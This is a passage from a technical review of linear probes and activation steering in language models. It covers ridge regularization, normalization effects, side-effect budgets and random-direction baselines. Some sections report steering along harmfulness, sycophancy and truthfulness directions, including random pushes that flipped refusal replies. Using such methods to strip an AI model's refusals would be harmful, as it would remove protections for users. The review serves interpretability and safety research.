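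With the right rules, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC across the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, and steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. Steering vectors kept less than probes in 11 of the 12. Part of this gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The gap remained in 9 of the 12 when class separation was measured in standard deviations instead.

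### When the probe decodes best and steers worst

The best probes in these experiments already included a substantial λ. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examined what happens without one. They started from the ridge formula for the weight of each principal component. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, this gives the component a typical weight of

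|w| ≈ σ_f / (σ_v · √n)

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target and σ_v that of the component. With 8,000 texts and σ_f = 1, an unrelated component gets a weight of about 0.01 if σ_v is 1, and about 1.1 if σ_v is 0.01. Anisotropic hidden states have many components with very low variance, and together they can dominate the direction of the probe.

Emneby and colleagues first tested a four-layer transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction depends only on the probabilities of these three states given the sequence so far, so they could calculate exactly what the model should output after any change to those probabilities. They used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so the data had no sampling noise. To steer, they made the smallest change to the transformer's hidden state that moved the probe's prediction to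 the desired value.

In the second test, Llama-2-7B completed the sentence "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The probe read the birth year from layer 8 at the last token of the name. Emneby and colleagues then replaced one person's hidden-state component along the tested direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's.

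In each test, they compared an unregularized probe, ridge probes with different penalties, and a direction (or, in the first test, a plane) trained directly on the results of interventions, a method called distributed alignment search. For the ridge probes, they used interventions only to choose among the penalties, and fitted each probe only to predict the target. Both errors in the table are mean squared errors.

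| Test | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularized probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Chosen ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
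| | Chosen ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unregularized probe predicted the target best in both tests, but interventions along it barely changed the output. In Llama-2-7B, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The chosen ridge probes predicted less well but steered almost as accurately as directions trained for steering, even though they were fitted without any intervention results. Increasing the ridge penalty further made the interventions less accurate.

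In Llama-2-7B, an ordinary held-out test would have shown that the unregularized probe was less accurate than the ridge probe. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the people, the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38, above the ridge probe's 0.28. In the small transformer, however, the unregularized probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet it did not steer the model. Held-out accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a probe steers. Emneby and colleagues do not report how well a ridge probe steers when held-out accuracy determines its penalty, which would be the closest comparison with normal practice.

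The small transformer is also an extreme case. The unregularized probe placed 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The standard deviation along that direction, about 10⁻⁹, is below the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so the signal the probe used there may be partly rounding error.

The interventions also differed in size. Swapping a component between two people moves the hidden state only as far as those people differ along that direction. In Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation was about 0.14 along the unregularized probe and 2.0 along the ridge probe, so swaps along the ridge probe were typically about 13 times as large. The swaps show that natural variation along the unregularized probe does not affect the predicted decade, but they don't test a push of equal length or equal side effect, which is closer to what Sadeghi and Becker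 measured.

### High variance is not causal importance

A preference for high-variance directions does not by itself explain why ridge probes steer well. In Llama-2-7B, the top principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the chosen ridge probe, but the probe put little weight on it. This fits the ridge formula, which gives no weight to a component that has no covariance with the target, however large its variance.

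Emneby and colleagues do not explain what this component represents. It may reflect massive activations, which full stops can trigger. Some names end in "Jr.", and a few such names could produce most of the variance.

A component this large also makes the two studies' penalties hard to compare. The chosen penalty for Llama-2-7B was 10,000 with 8,000 texts, which adds 1.25 to every component's variance. The top component alone contributes 25,570/4,096, or about 6.2, to the average variance per coordinate, τ. The chosen penalty is therefore at most 0.2τ, far below the 10τ–316τ at which Sadeghi and Becker found the strongest steering. One dominant component can raise τ without changing anything about the concept, so the best multiple of τ in one model may be a poor choice in another.

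### Detection and steering in AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues compared probes and mean differences on far more concepts. Their benchmark, AXBENCH, covers 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model rates the steered outputs for concept, relevance and fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
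|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Similarly, with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into a large dictionary of features, choosing the feature that best detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

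The mean difference detected concepts much better in AXBENCH than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probably because the task was easier. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so the probe had little room to improve by adjusting for noise. AXBENCH therefore shows that equally good detectors can steer very differently, but it provides little evidence about whether the best detector is a poor steering vector.

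Part of the difference in steering may also come from steering strength. Wu and colleagues scaled the strength by the largest activation observed along each vector, so if hidden states vary less along the probe than along the mean difference, the same 14 factors produce weaker pushes along the probe. Choosing the best factor for each concept corrects for this only if one of the 14 is large enough.

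The vector trained for both tasks shows that a single direction can be good at both detection and steering. Its detection was statistically indistinguishable from the best, and it steered more than twice as well as the mean difference. So although the mean difference is a better default for steering than a probe, it can be far from the best steering vector.

### Decodable but does not steer

If a probe detects a concept accurately but adding its vector does not change the model's behaviour, the model may still use the concept. In the birth-year experiment, the unregularized probe decoded birth years but did not steer. The choice of direction caused this failure, since a different direction at the same layer of the same model moved the predicted decade towards the right one.

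The choice of layer can mislead in the same way. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe did almost as well at layer 28 (AUROC 0.937) as at layer 14 (0.960). But steering with the mean difference had far less effect on the answers at layer 28 (0.011) than at layer 14 (0.333), even though the side effect allowed at layer 28 was almost five times as large. An experiment at layer 28 alone would have missed the effect at layer 14. The model may have used the information before layer 28 and merely carried it forward.

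*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports many failed attempts to steer Llama-3.1-8B. The model sometimes answers a medical question incorrectly after long reasoning, although it answers the same question correctly in at least 60% of its attempts. Liu calls this overthinking. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. Liu then tested 29 ways of adding fixed vectors on 1,273 questions, and none noticeably improved the model's accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failures.

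Adding vectors had not corrected the model's answers, but erasing the overthinking direction with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Erasing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The model's answers therefore depended on something along the overthinking direction. Liu found that about 88% of this direction was shared with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

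Given the erasure result, we cannot conclude that the direction is irrelevant just because steering failed. But the result does not show that the model uses a representation of overthinking. The damage could come entirely from the shared part, which may carry information the model needs to answer medical questions in general.

The opposite inference can also fail. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that an intervention can push hidden states to values that never occur naturally and so activate pathways the model does not normally use. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk in Llama-2-7B by swapping in values that the model had produced for other people.

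The conclusion that a network does not use what a probe reads is stronger when researchers have searched for a direction that changes the output and found none. In the small transformer, seven principal components held more than 99.9% of the unregularized probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues trained directions on interventions within the space of these seven components and found none that changed the output. The network therefore does not seem to use what the probe reads there, at least within the natural range of variation. The same search on the 100 heaviest components in Llama-2-7B also failed, but those held only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight.

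## How the size of hidden states affects steering strength

A steering vector can point in a good direction and still seem to fail because the push is too weak. The strength of a push depends on the size of the hidden state that receives it, because each block of a transformer normalizes its input. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMS normalization, which has this formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

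RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d) = ‖h‖ / √d

Here g contains a learned gain for each coordinate, and ⊙ denotes coordinate-wise multiplication. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the token's own coordinates. Unlike subtracting the mean hidden state μ, this removes only the part of the common offset that is equal in all coordinates.

### How one large coordinate weakens a push

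In the toy model, suppose a hidden state has 50 in coordinate 1, 0 in coordinate 2, and values of about 1 in size in the other 98 coordinates. Adding 2 to coordinate 2 makes the sum of squares 2,500 + 4 + 98 = 2,602, so the RMS is 5.1. Ignoring the gain, the next block receives 2/5.1, or about 0.39, in coordinate 2. If coordinate 1 were 0, it would receive about 2.0 there.

The weakening also varies from text to text. The block receives 0.63 when coordinate 1 is 30, and 0.28 when coordinate 1 is 70. A learned gain can enlarge coordinate 2, but it cannot remove this variation because it applies the same factor to every text. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect for video generators, under both RMS normalization and LayerNorm.

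For a small push δ, the formula in *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives

change in normalized h ≈ (√d / ‖h‖) · (δ − h (h · δ) / ‖h‖²)

The first factor divides the push by the size of the hidden state. The bracket removes the part of the push that lies along h, because normalization cancels any change that affects only length. Adding 2 to coordinate 1 in the toy model therefore raises that coordinate's normalized value by only about 0.014 and shrinks the others by about 4%.

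For a push of any size, let v and u = h/‖h‖ have length 1, and let ρ = c/‖h‖. Then, again without the gain,

RMSNorm(h + cv) = √d · (u + ρv) / √(1 + 2ρ (u · v) + ρ²)

The coefficient c matters only through its ratio ρ to the norm of the hidden state. When ρ is very large, the result is close to √d · v for every text. In an experiment in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a coefficient of 500 was at most 0.39 times the norm of the hidden states. The effect saturated at 1,500, where the added vector had about the same norm as the hidden states.

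### The same coefficient in different models, layers and tokens

Sadeghi and Becker measured within-class variances of about 0.01 per coordinate in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding 1 to a coordinate therefore moves it by ten standard deviations in LLaMA and by less than 0.02 standard deviations in Gemma. The norms of whole hidden states were about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma, so a steering vector of length 4 is 40%, 10% and 0.01% of the norm, respectively.

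Hidden-state norms also grow with depth, so a coefficient that works at one layer may do little at a later one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of each added vector divided by the average hidden-state norm at its layer.

Within a layer, hidden-state norms differ most between the first token and the rest. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm was 8% of the mean at the last prompt token but 140% across all prompt tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 7% and 479%. Norms varied much less across generated tokens, with a standard deviation of 11–13% of the mean in these two models.

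Massive activations produce most of this gap. In the earlier example, the hidden state with two coordinates of 1,000 had a length of about 1,416, compared with 64 for a token without the extreme values. A steering vector of length 10 is 16% of the smaller length but only 0.7% of the larger, so adding it to the token with massive activations barely changes the nearly constant input that attention sinks depend on.

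Scaling the push to each token's own norm removes this protection. At 16% of the norm, the push on the token with massive activations would have a length of about 220, more than three times the length of the token's hidden state outside its two extreme coordinates. This could change the token's key and disturb attention to it. Expressing the push as a fraction of the average norm instead understates its size for ordinary tokens. In a text of 20 tokens that includes one token with massive activations, the average is about 132, so a push of 10% of the average is 21% of an ordinary token's norm.

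### Four ways to set the dose

| Dose measure | What it holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | Multiple of the steering vector | Size of the push relative to the hidden state |
| Share of the norm | Length of the push divided by the norm | Size relative to natural variation; disturbance per unit of length |
| Rotation at fixed norm | Angle of rotation, or final cosine with the steering vector | Size relative to natural variation; disturbance per degree |
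| Fixed side effect | Average KL divergence on chosen neutral texts | Length of the push; effects on other texts and later tokens |

Xenos and colleagues set steering strength as a share of each token's norm, arguing that this makes strengths comparable across layers and models. Gemma-3-12B is a counterexample. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering at 10% of the norm had a side effect about 100 times as large in Gemma-3-12B as in the other two models, so they used 1% for it instead.

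The common offset is a likely reason. In Gemma, a steering push of 10% of the norm has a length of about 4,000. With 3,840 coordinates and the variances above, hidden states of the same class typically lie 3,900 to 5,200 from their mean, so the push is about as large as the natural variation. In LLaMA, a 10% push has a length of 1, and the typical distance from the mean is about 6. These figures are rough because the norms and variances may come from different texts, but they suggest that most of Gemma's norm is offset, so a push of the same percentage disturbs its hidden states much more than LLaMA's.

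Rotation has the same weakness, because its angles are measured from the origin. The toy model's average cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees in an even cloud around the origin. A rotation of 10 degrees is therefore much larger relative to the typical angle between states in the toy model than in the even cloud. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated their experiment with rotations, they used angles of 1 to 40 degrees for LLaMA and Qwen but 0.1 to 4 degrees for Gemma.

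### Why equal length does not give equal disturbance

Let p_c(y) be the probability that the model gives to next token y after a push of cv. The side effect on one text is

KL(c) = Σ p₀(y) · [log p₀(y) − log p_c(y)]

where the sum runs over all tokens y. This is zero at c = 0. Its slope there is minus the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities, which is also zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. The second derivative is the average squared slope of log p_c(y), weighted by p₀(y). Writing this as vᵀFv and averaging over neutral texts gives

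κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

The matrix F is the Fisher information, the average of ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ, with gradients taken with respect to the hidden state. Doubling a small push quadruples its side effect. Two pushes of equal length have the same side effect only if vᵀFv is the same for both directions v.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains the differences by writing F as JᵀHJ. The matrix J describes how the final hidden state responds to small changes at the steered layer. It includes the effect of every normalization in between, so large hidden states reduce F. H is the covariance of the output embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A few tokens usually have most of the probability, so H is concentrated in a few directions.

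Suppose the later layers of the toy model respond equally to every coordinate of the normalized hidden state. When coordinate 1 is 50, the formula for small pushes gives a vᵀFv about 26 times smaller for coordinate 1 than for coordinate 2, so a push of the same length has a side effect about 26 times smaller. Because the side effect grows with the square of the push's length, a push on coordinate 1 must be about five times as long to have the same side effect as one on coordinate 2.

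Wang and colleagues used F to find the push that changes a concept by a set amount with the smallest side effects. If q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, this push points along F⁻¹q. The formula resembles the Fisher discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, but F describes how the later layers respond, while Σ_W describes how hidden states spread. They tested this direction on three kinds of verb inflection, such as changing "run" to "runs", and pushed along each direction until the concept reached the same probability. Steering along q caused a median of 1.3 times as much KL divergence on unrelated tokens as steering along F⁻¹q in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. Grammatical endings correspond to specific tokens, so the benefit may differ for broader concepts such as truthfulness.

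The quadratic approximation of the KL divergence holds only for small pushes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the true divergence can be larger or smaller than this estimate. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead uses an upper bound, a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits. If the logits respond linearly and a push of length 1 changes them by a vector of length a, then a push of any length c up to 2√ε/a keeps the KL divergence to at most ε. The paper adds terms for nonlinear responses.

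### What an equal side effect leaves uncontrolled

Solving the approximation for c shows what a comparison at a fixed side effect measures. If s is a score for the target behaviour, then

change in s ≈ c (v · ∇s) = √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour relative to how much they disturb the model's predictions. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses this argument to justify matching directions by KL divergence instead of length when auditing steering vectors.

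They also note that the match depends on the model, the neutral prompts and the number of tokens used to measure the divergence. Their target was about 0.1 over 16 tokens, while Sadeghi and Becker used budgets of 0.001 to 0.003 at the next token only. Luo and colleagues describe a matched KL divergence as "an operating point rather than a dose", because the effect at one level does not reliably predict the effect at another. Sadeghi and Becker's main result was still stable over a moderate range, with the best steering direction staying at 3τ or beyond in all six combinations of model and concept from a quarter of their budget to four times it.

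Two steering interventions can also be equally strong on neutral text but differ in strength on the task texts. This happened in Sadeghi and Becker's rotation experiment, which used a gate to reduce the rotation for some hidden states. For directions near the best probe, the gate opened roughly two to ten times as wide on the task texts as on neutral sentences in LLaMA and Qwen. For the mean difference, it opened about equally wide on both kinds of text. The comparison therefore favoured directions near the probe, even though the measured side effects were equal.

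When vᵀFv is very small, reaching the budget takes a very long push along v, which can move the hidden state far outside its natural range, where the approximation no longer holds.

Limiting the loss of benchmark accuracy is more direct but leaves similar gaps. Raj steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, using the strongest setting whose estimated loss on three benchmarks stayed within a limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. This share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. Some settings that met the limit still damaged abilities the benchmarks did not test.

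### Should steering preserve the norm?

Researchers who rotate hidden states often assume that a hidden state's direction encodes concepts and that keeping its norm unchanged protects the quality of the text. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

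Scaling hidden states to a norm of 1 changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on the norm alone scored 45–58%, close to chance.

This test is weak for the Llama and Qwen models because their hidden-state norms at the last prompt token varied by less than 10% on average, so dividing by the norm was almost the same as dividing by a constant. Gemma-2-9B provides better evidence because its norms varied by 53%. Probes on its scaled hidden states were still nearly as accurate as probes on unscaled ones, for example 71.0% against 71.6% on one sentiment dataset.

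To separate angle from norm in steering, Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each hidden state according to

h → β‖h‖ · (γv + √(1 − γ²) · n)

Here v is the steering vector and n is the part of h perpendicular to v, both scaled to length 1. γ sets the cosine between the new hidden state and v, and β sets the norm, with β = 1 leaving it unchanged. The table shows average perplexity on unrelated text as a multiple of its value without steering, and the change in the task score in percentage points.

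| Cosine γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that strict norm preservation is not always the right constraint. Their results support this, but the norm matters most at strengths too high for practical use. At a steering strength of γ = 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity was still more than 80 times its normal value, and the task gain was smaller than at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.3, where steering already achieved most of its benefit, changing the norm made almost no difference. The largest norm they tested worked best at high strengths, so the optimum may be higher still.

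One proposed explanation for why a larger norm helps steering is that it leaves more room for information other than the concept. A simpler explanation is that a larger norm may make a steered hidden state harder for later layers to change. Each block normalizes its input, so it computes the same output for two hidden states that differ only in length. Adding that output changes the longer hidden state's direction less.

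Preserving the norm was not enough to keep the text fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two norm-preserving methods that reached the same average cosine with the steering vector. One added a fixed vector and then restored the norm, and the other rotated every hidden state by a fixed angle. At high strengths, the fixed rotation raised perplexity much more. Methods with the same average cosine can therefore differ in important ways in how they treat individual tokens.

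### What theory predicts as steering gets stronger

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which each context has its own freely trained vector and a single linear layer turns this vector into logits. The model has no normalization and fits its training data perfectly. Each concept is a set of vocabulary tokens.

As the coefficient for steering this model along the mean difference increases, the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at a larger coefficient than other tokens. The probabilities of the few tokens that the mean difference favours most keep rising, and the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

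If a model's predictions match the data exactly, steering raises its average loss by the average KL divergence between its original and steered predictions, so any push that changes the predictions makes them worse. For small c, the Fisher approximation gives this increase as ½c² times the average variance of the change in the logits per unit of c. A real model does not fit its data perfectly, so a small push could improve its predictions, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the expected U-shaped loss curve around zero in every model they measured on a million tokens of web text.

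The quadratic growth cannot continue in a real transformer. Each block receives a normalized input, so its output stays bounded while cv keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the final hidden state therefore approaches RMSNorm(v) (or its LayerNorm equivalent), and the predictions stop depending on the prompt. The loss levels off at a high value. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens for "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter", and those for "math" included "algebra" and "geometric".

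Experiments on eleven models confirmed the peaks in token probabilities and the plateau in the loss. The probability of the concept in generated text mostly followed the predicted S-shape. But for some layers and concepts, punctuation became the most likely output at certain steering strengths and the text broke down.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest coefficient at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. Among coefficients up to that value, they recommend the one that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the increase in loss below a set limit. This choice is still a compromise because the peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, so the same coefficient can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

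## Which random directions make a fair baseline

Researchers usually judge a steering vector by comparing it with random vectors that have the same length or produce the same side effect. The meaning of this comparison depends on how they draw the random vectors.

The simplest choice is a uniform direction, which favours no part of the space. To get one, draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution and scale the result to length 1. A covariance-matched direction comes instead from a normal distribution with the covariance of the hidden states:

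uniform: v = z / ‖z‖, with z drawn from N(0, I)

covariance-matched: v = z / ‖z‖, with z drawn from N(0, Σ)

The two behave very differently in the toy model.

| | Uniform | Covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square cosine with coordinate 1 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Root-mean-square cosine between two such directions | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average variance of hidden states along the direction | 2 | 35 |

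A uniformly random direction is nearly perpendicular to the dominant direction, as it is to any fixed vector, but a steering vector usually isn't. Even if its labels are meaningless, a vector computed from hidden states partly aligns with dominant directions because of chance differences between texts. Its effect can therefore differ from that of a uniformly random direction even if it represents no concept.

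The same problem affects cosines. Zeng and colleagues compare the cosines between their text and image steering vectors with those between uniformly random directions. The random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.018 in their three models, so by this baseline a cosine of 0.08 is more than four standard deviations above chance. But the mean-difference vectors for two unrelated concepts could easily have a cosine that high if both lean towards the same few directions.

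### Autoencoder errors in GPT-2

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state from a dictionary of features, and the result always differs a little from the original. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced hidden states in GPT-2 with their reconstructions and found that the next-token predictions changed much more than when he used points at the same distance in uniformly random directions. He called the reconstruction errors pathological, but noted that real hidden states are not spread evenly, which might explain part of the gap.

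Heimersheim and Mendel had tried a more realistic baseline in related experiments. They drew random points with the mean and covariance of real hidden states, and moved each original state h towards such a point x. After a fraction t of the distance, the state is

(1 − t)h + t·x

The push therefore adds a random component and also shrinks everything h contained about the text, so it is an unfair baseline for a push that leaves h in place.

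Lee and Heimersheim (2024) fixed this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* by using the difference between two random points, neither of which was the original state. They tested this baseline on about 2 million tokens of web text. Pushes along these differences changed the predictions less than pushes that subtracted the original state, but more than pushes in uniform directions.

Against this baseline, the autoencoder errors no longer looked pathological. For most of the autoencoders tested, the errors at layer 6 caused nearly the same KL divergence as the matched random differences. The agreement varied considerably across layers, so anisotropy explains much of the original gap but perhaps not all.

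The matched baseline also weakened a result in favour of autoencoders. Pushing along any of their features changed the predictions more than pushing in a uniformly random direction, which had suggested that the features were important to the model. Compared with the matched baseline, features from some autoencoders had more effect and those from others had less. The effects were larger for autoencoders that use fewer features at a time.

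Matching the mean and covariance may not be enough. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved hidden states at layer 1 towards either other real hidden states or random points with the same mean and covariance. In both cases the final hidden state changed little at first and then abruptly. The steepest change came after an average distance of 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random ones, so GPT-2 responds to some structure that the mean and covariance don't capture.

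But Lee and Heimersheim found almost no gap between differences of two real states and differences of two random points. One possible reason is that a push towards a real state ends at a state the model would have had for another text, while a push along a difference need not end at such a state. The covariance may then describe typical directions well enough, but not typical hidden states. The two experiments also used different layers and measures, so this explanation is tentative.

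### Three baselines for one steering vector

Luo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of null directions for steering. They steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with a mean-difference vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. On 128 two-choice questions, the vector raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other by 4.23 on average.

They then drew 320 random directions from each of three families. The first was uniform. The second was uniform within the space of the top eight principal components of the hidden states. The third used the same contrastive pairs as the steering vector, but reversed each pair's difference d_i with probability one half before averaging:

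v = average of ε_i d_i, with each ε_i equal to +1 or −1 at random

This sign-randomized family keeps the texts and the method of construction but scrambles the labels. Luo and colleagues scaled all 960 directions so that each had nearly the same side effect on neutral prompts, without looking at their effect on sycophancy.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with steering vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
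|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance. With that threshold, the steering vector passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third. The p-value is the number of null directions that do at least as well as the steering vector, plus one, divided by the number of draws plus one. An earlier run with 100 draws per family could not have passed, because its smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.03 after correction for three comparisons.

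The test also required the vector to do well on the questions where it did worst, and the vector failed this part against all three families. Its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions was −1.5, so it moved at least seven answers clearly in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues do not know how often this part of the test would detect a real effect, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof rather than evidence against the vector.

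A vector for continuing English text in French passed their full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector for removing toxic language passed it in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held up in a check that allowed the random signs to be slightly unbalanced.

The second family's cosines also show that about 91% of the squared length of the steering vector v lies within the top eight components. This share follows from the cosines' standard deviation of 0.34, because the average squared cosine between v and a uniform direction in an eight-dimensional space is the share of v's squared length inside that space, divided by eight. A uniform direction in Qwen3-14B's full 5,120 dimensions has almost none of its length in those components. This fits the worry about uniform baselines, although the contrastive texts may themselves have helped determine the components.

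### Random pushes have effects of their own

Uniformly random directions raised the intended answer by 1.12 on average, about 26% of the steering vector's effect. Each direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so any effect that reverses when the direction is flipped cancels in this average. The remaining effect must come from disturbing the model in general.

Reversing the steering vector separates these two kinds of effect. The original vector changed the score by 4.23, and the reversed vector changed it by −3.90. Half the sum of these changes, 0.17, is the part of the effect that does not depend on the vector's sign, and half their difference, 4.07, is the part that does. General disturbance therefore explains very little of the vector's effect.

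General disturbance to the model can cause most of the effect when the outcome is a count of changed answers. Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction, adding vectors with half or all of the hidden state's norm. An earlier experiment had flipped 23% of replies between refusal and compliance, but it had no random control. In the new one, the harmfulness direction consistently shifted the model's preference one way but flipped no replies. Random vectors of the same length moved preferences towards zero, which flipped many borderline replies. The 95th percentile of flip rates across 20 random directions was 61% for the shorter vectors and 83% for the longer ones. Any vector large enough to disrupt the model can flip replies, so the earlier 23% is weak evidence about harmfulness.

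Raj found more reassuring results across 109 steering settings in four models. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended behaviour on new questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Uniformly random directions of equal length, uniformly random directions with an equal side effect, and directions from shuffled labels all had average effects close to zero.

However, the average was near zero partly because of the design. Raj steered behaviours both up and down, so a disturbance that always raised a behaviour would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other. Shuffled labels also produce a direction and its opposite equally often. The spread of the null effects is more informative than their average, but with 20 draws per family Raj could describe it only roughly. The results are strong evidence that the steering vector's direction matters, but Raj does not claim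 that any vector is the unique representation of its behaviour.

### How shuffled labels preserve the concept

Sign randomization removes the concept from the average of many null directions, because the random signs average to zero, but it does not remove the concept from each individual direction.

If every contrastive pair differs by exactly the same vector d, randomly swapping the labels within pairs and averaging the differences gives a positive or negative multiple of d. With 100 pairs, this average is typically only a tenth as long as the original, but scaling every direction to the same side effect removes that difference. About half of the null directions are then identical to the steering vector, and the rest are its opposite. The steering vector therefore can't beat this baseline, even though it comes from perfectly consistent pairs.

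For less uniform pairs, Luo and colleagues derive an approximate formula. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1. With n pairs, the randomized average has a component along u with standard deviation

√(average of (d_i · u)²) / √n

and its length is close to

√(average of ‖d_i‖²) / √n

The factor √n cancels when one divides the first by the second, so the cosine between a null direction and the steering vector has a standard deviation of about

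A = √(average of (d_i · u)²) / √(average of ‖d_i‖²)

A² is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the steering vector. Collecting more pairs does not lower it. In the sycophancy experiment, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of layer and text set in Qwen models, the standard deviation was at least 0.44. Uniformly random directions in the same spaces would give a standard deviation below 0.02.

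The four sign-randomized directions that beat the steering vector did well because they were nearly the same vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 to it. The p-value of 0.016 is valid despite this overlap, because if the labels carried no information, it would be arbitrary which text in each pair counted as positive, and the steering vector would be one more random draw. But failing such a test is weak evidence that the concept is missing, because the test compares the vector with many close copies of itself.

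Passing the shuffled-label test doesn't establish which concept a steering vector represents. In the texts used to build this vector, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so shuffling the labels cannot separate a direction for honest disagreement from a direction for saying "No".

Luo and colleagues tested for this with another set of facts, each presented once by a user who was wrong and once by a user who was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in all four combinations. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the user who was right. This suggests a general tendency to contradict people, which a baseline of random directions from any family would not have revealed.

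### When a matched baseline is too strict

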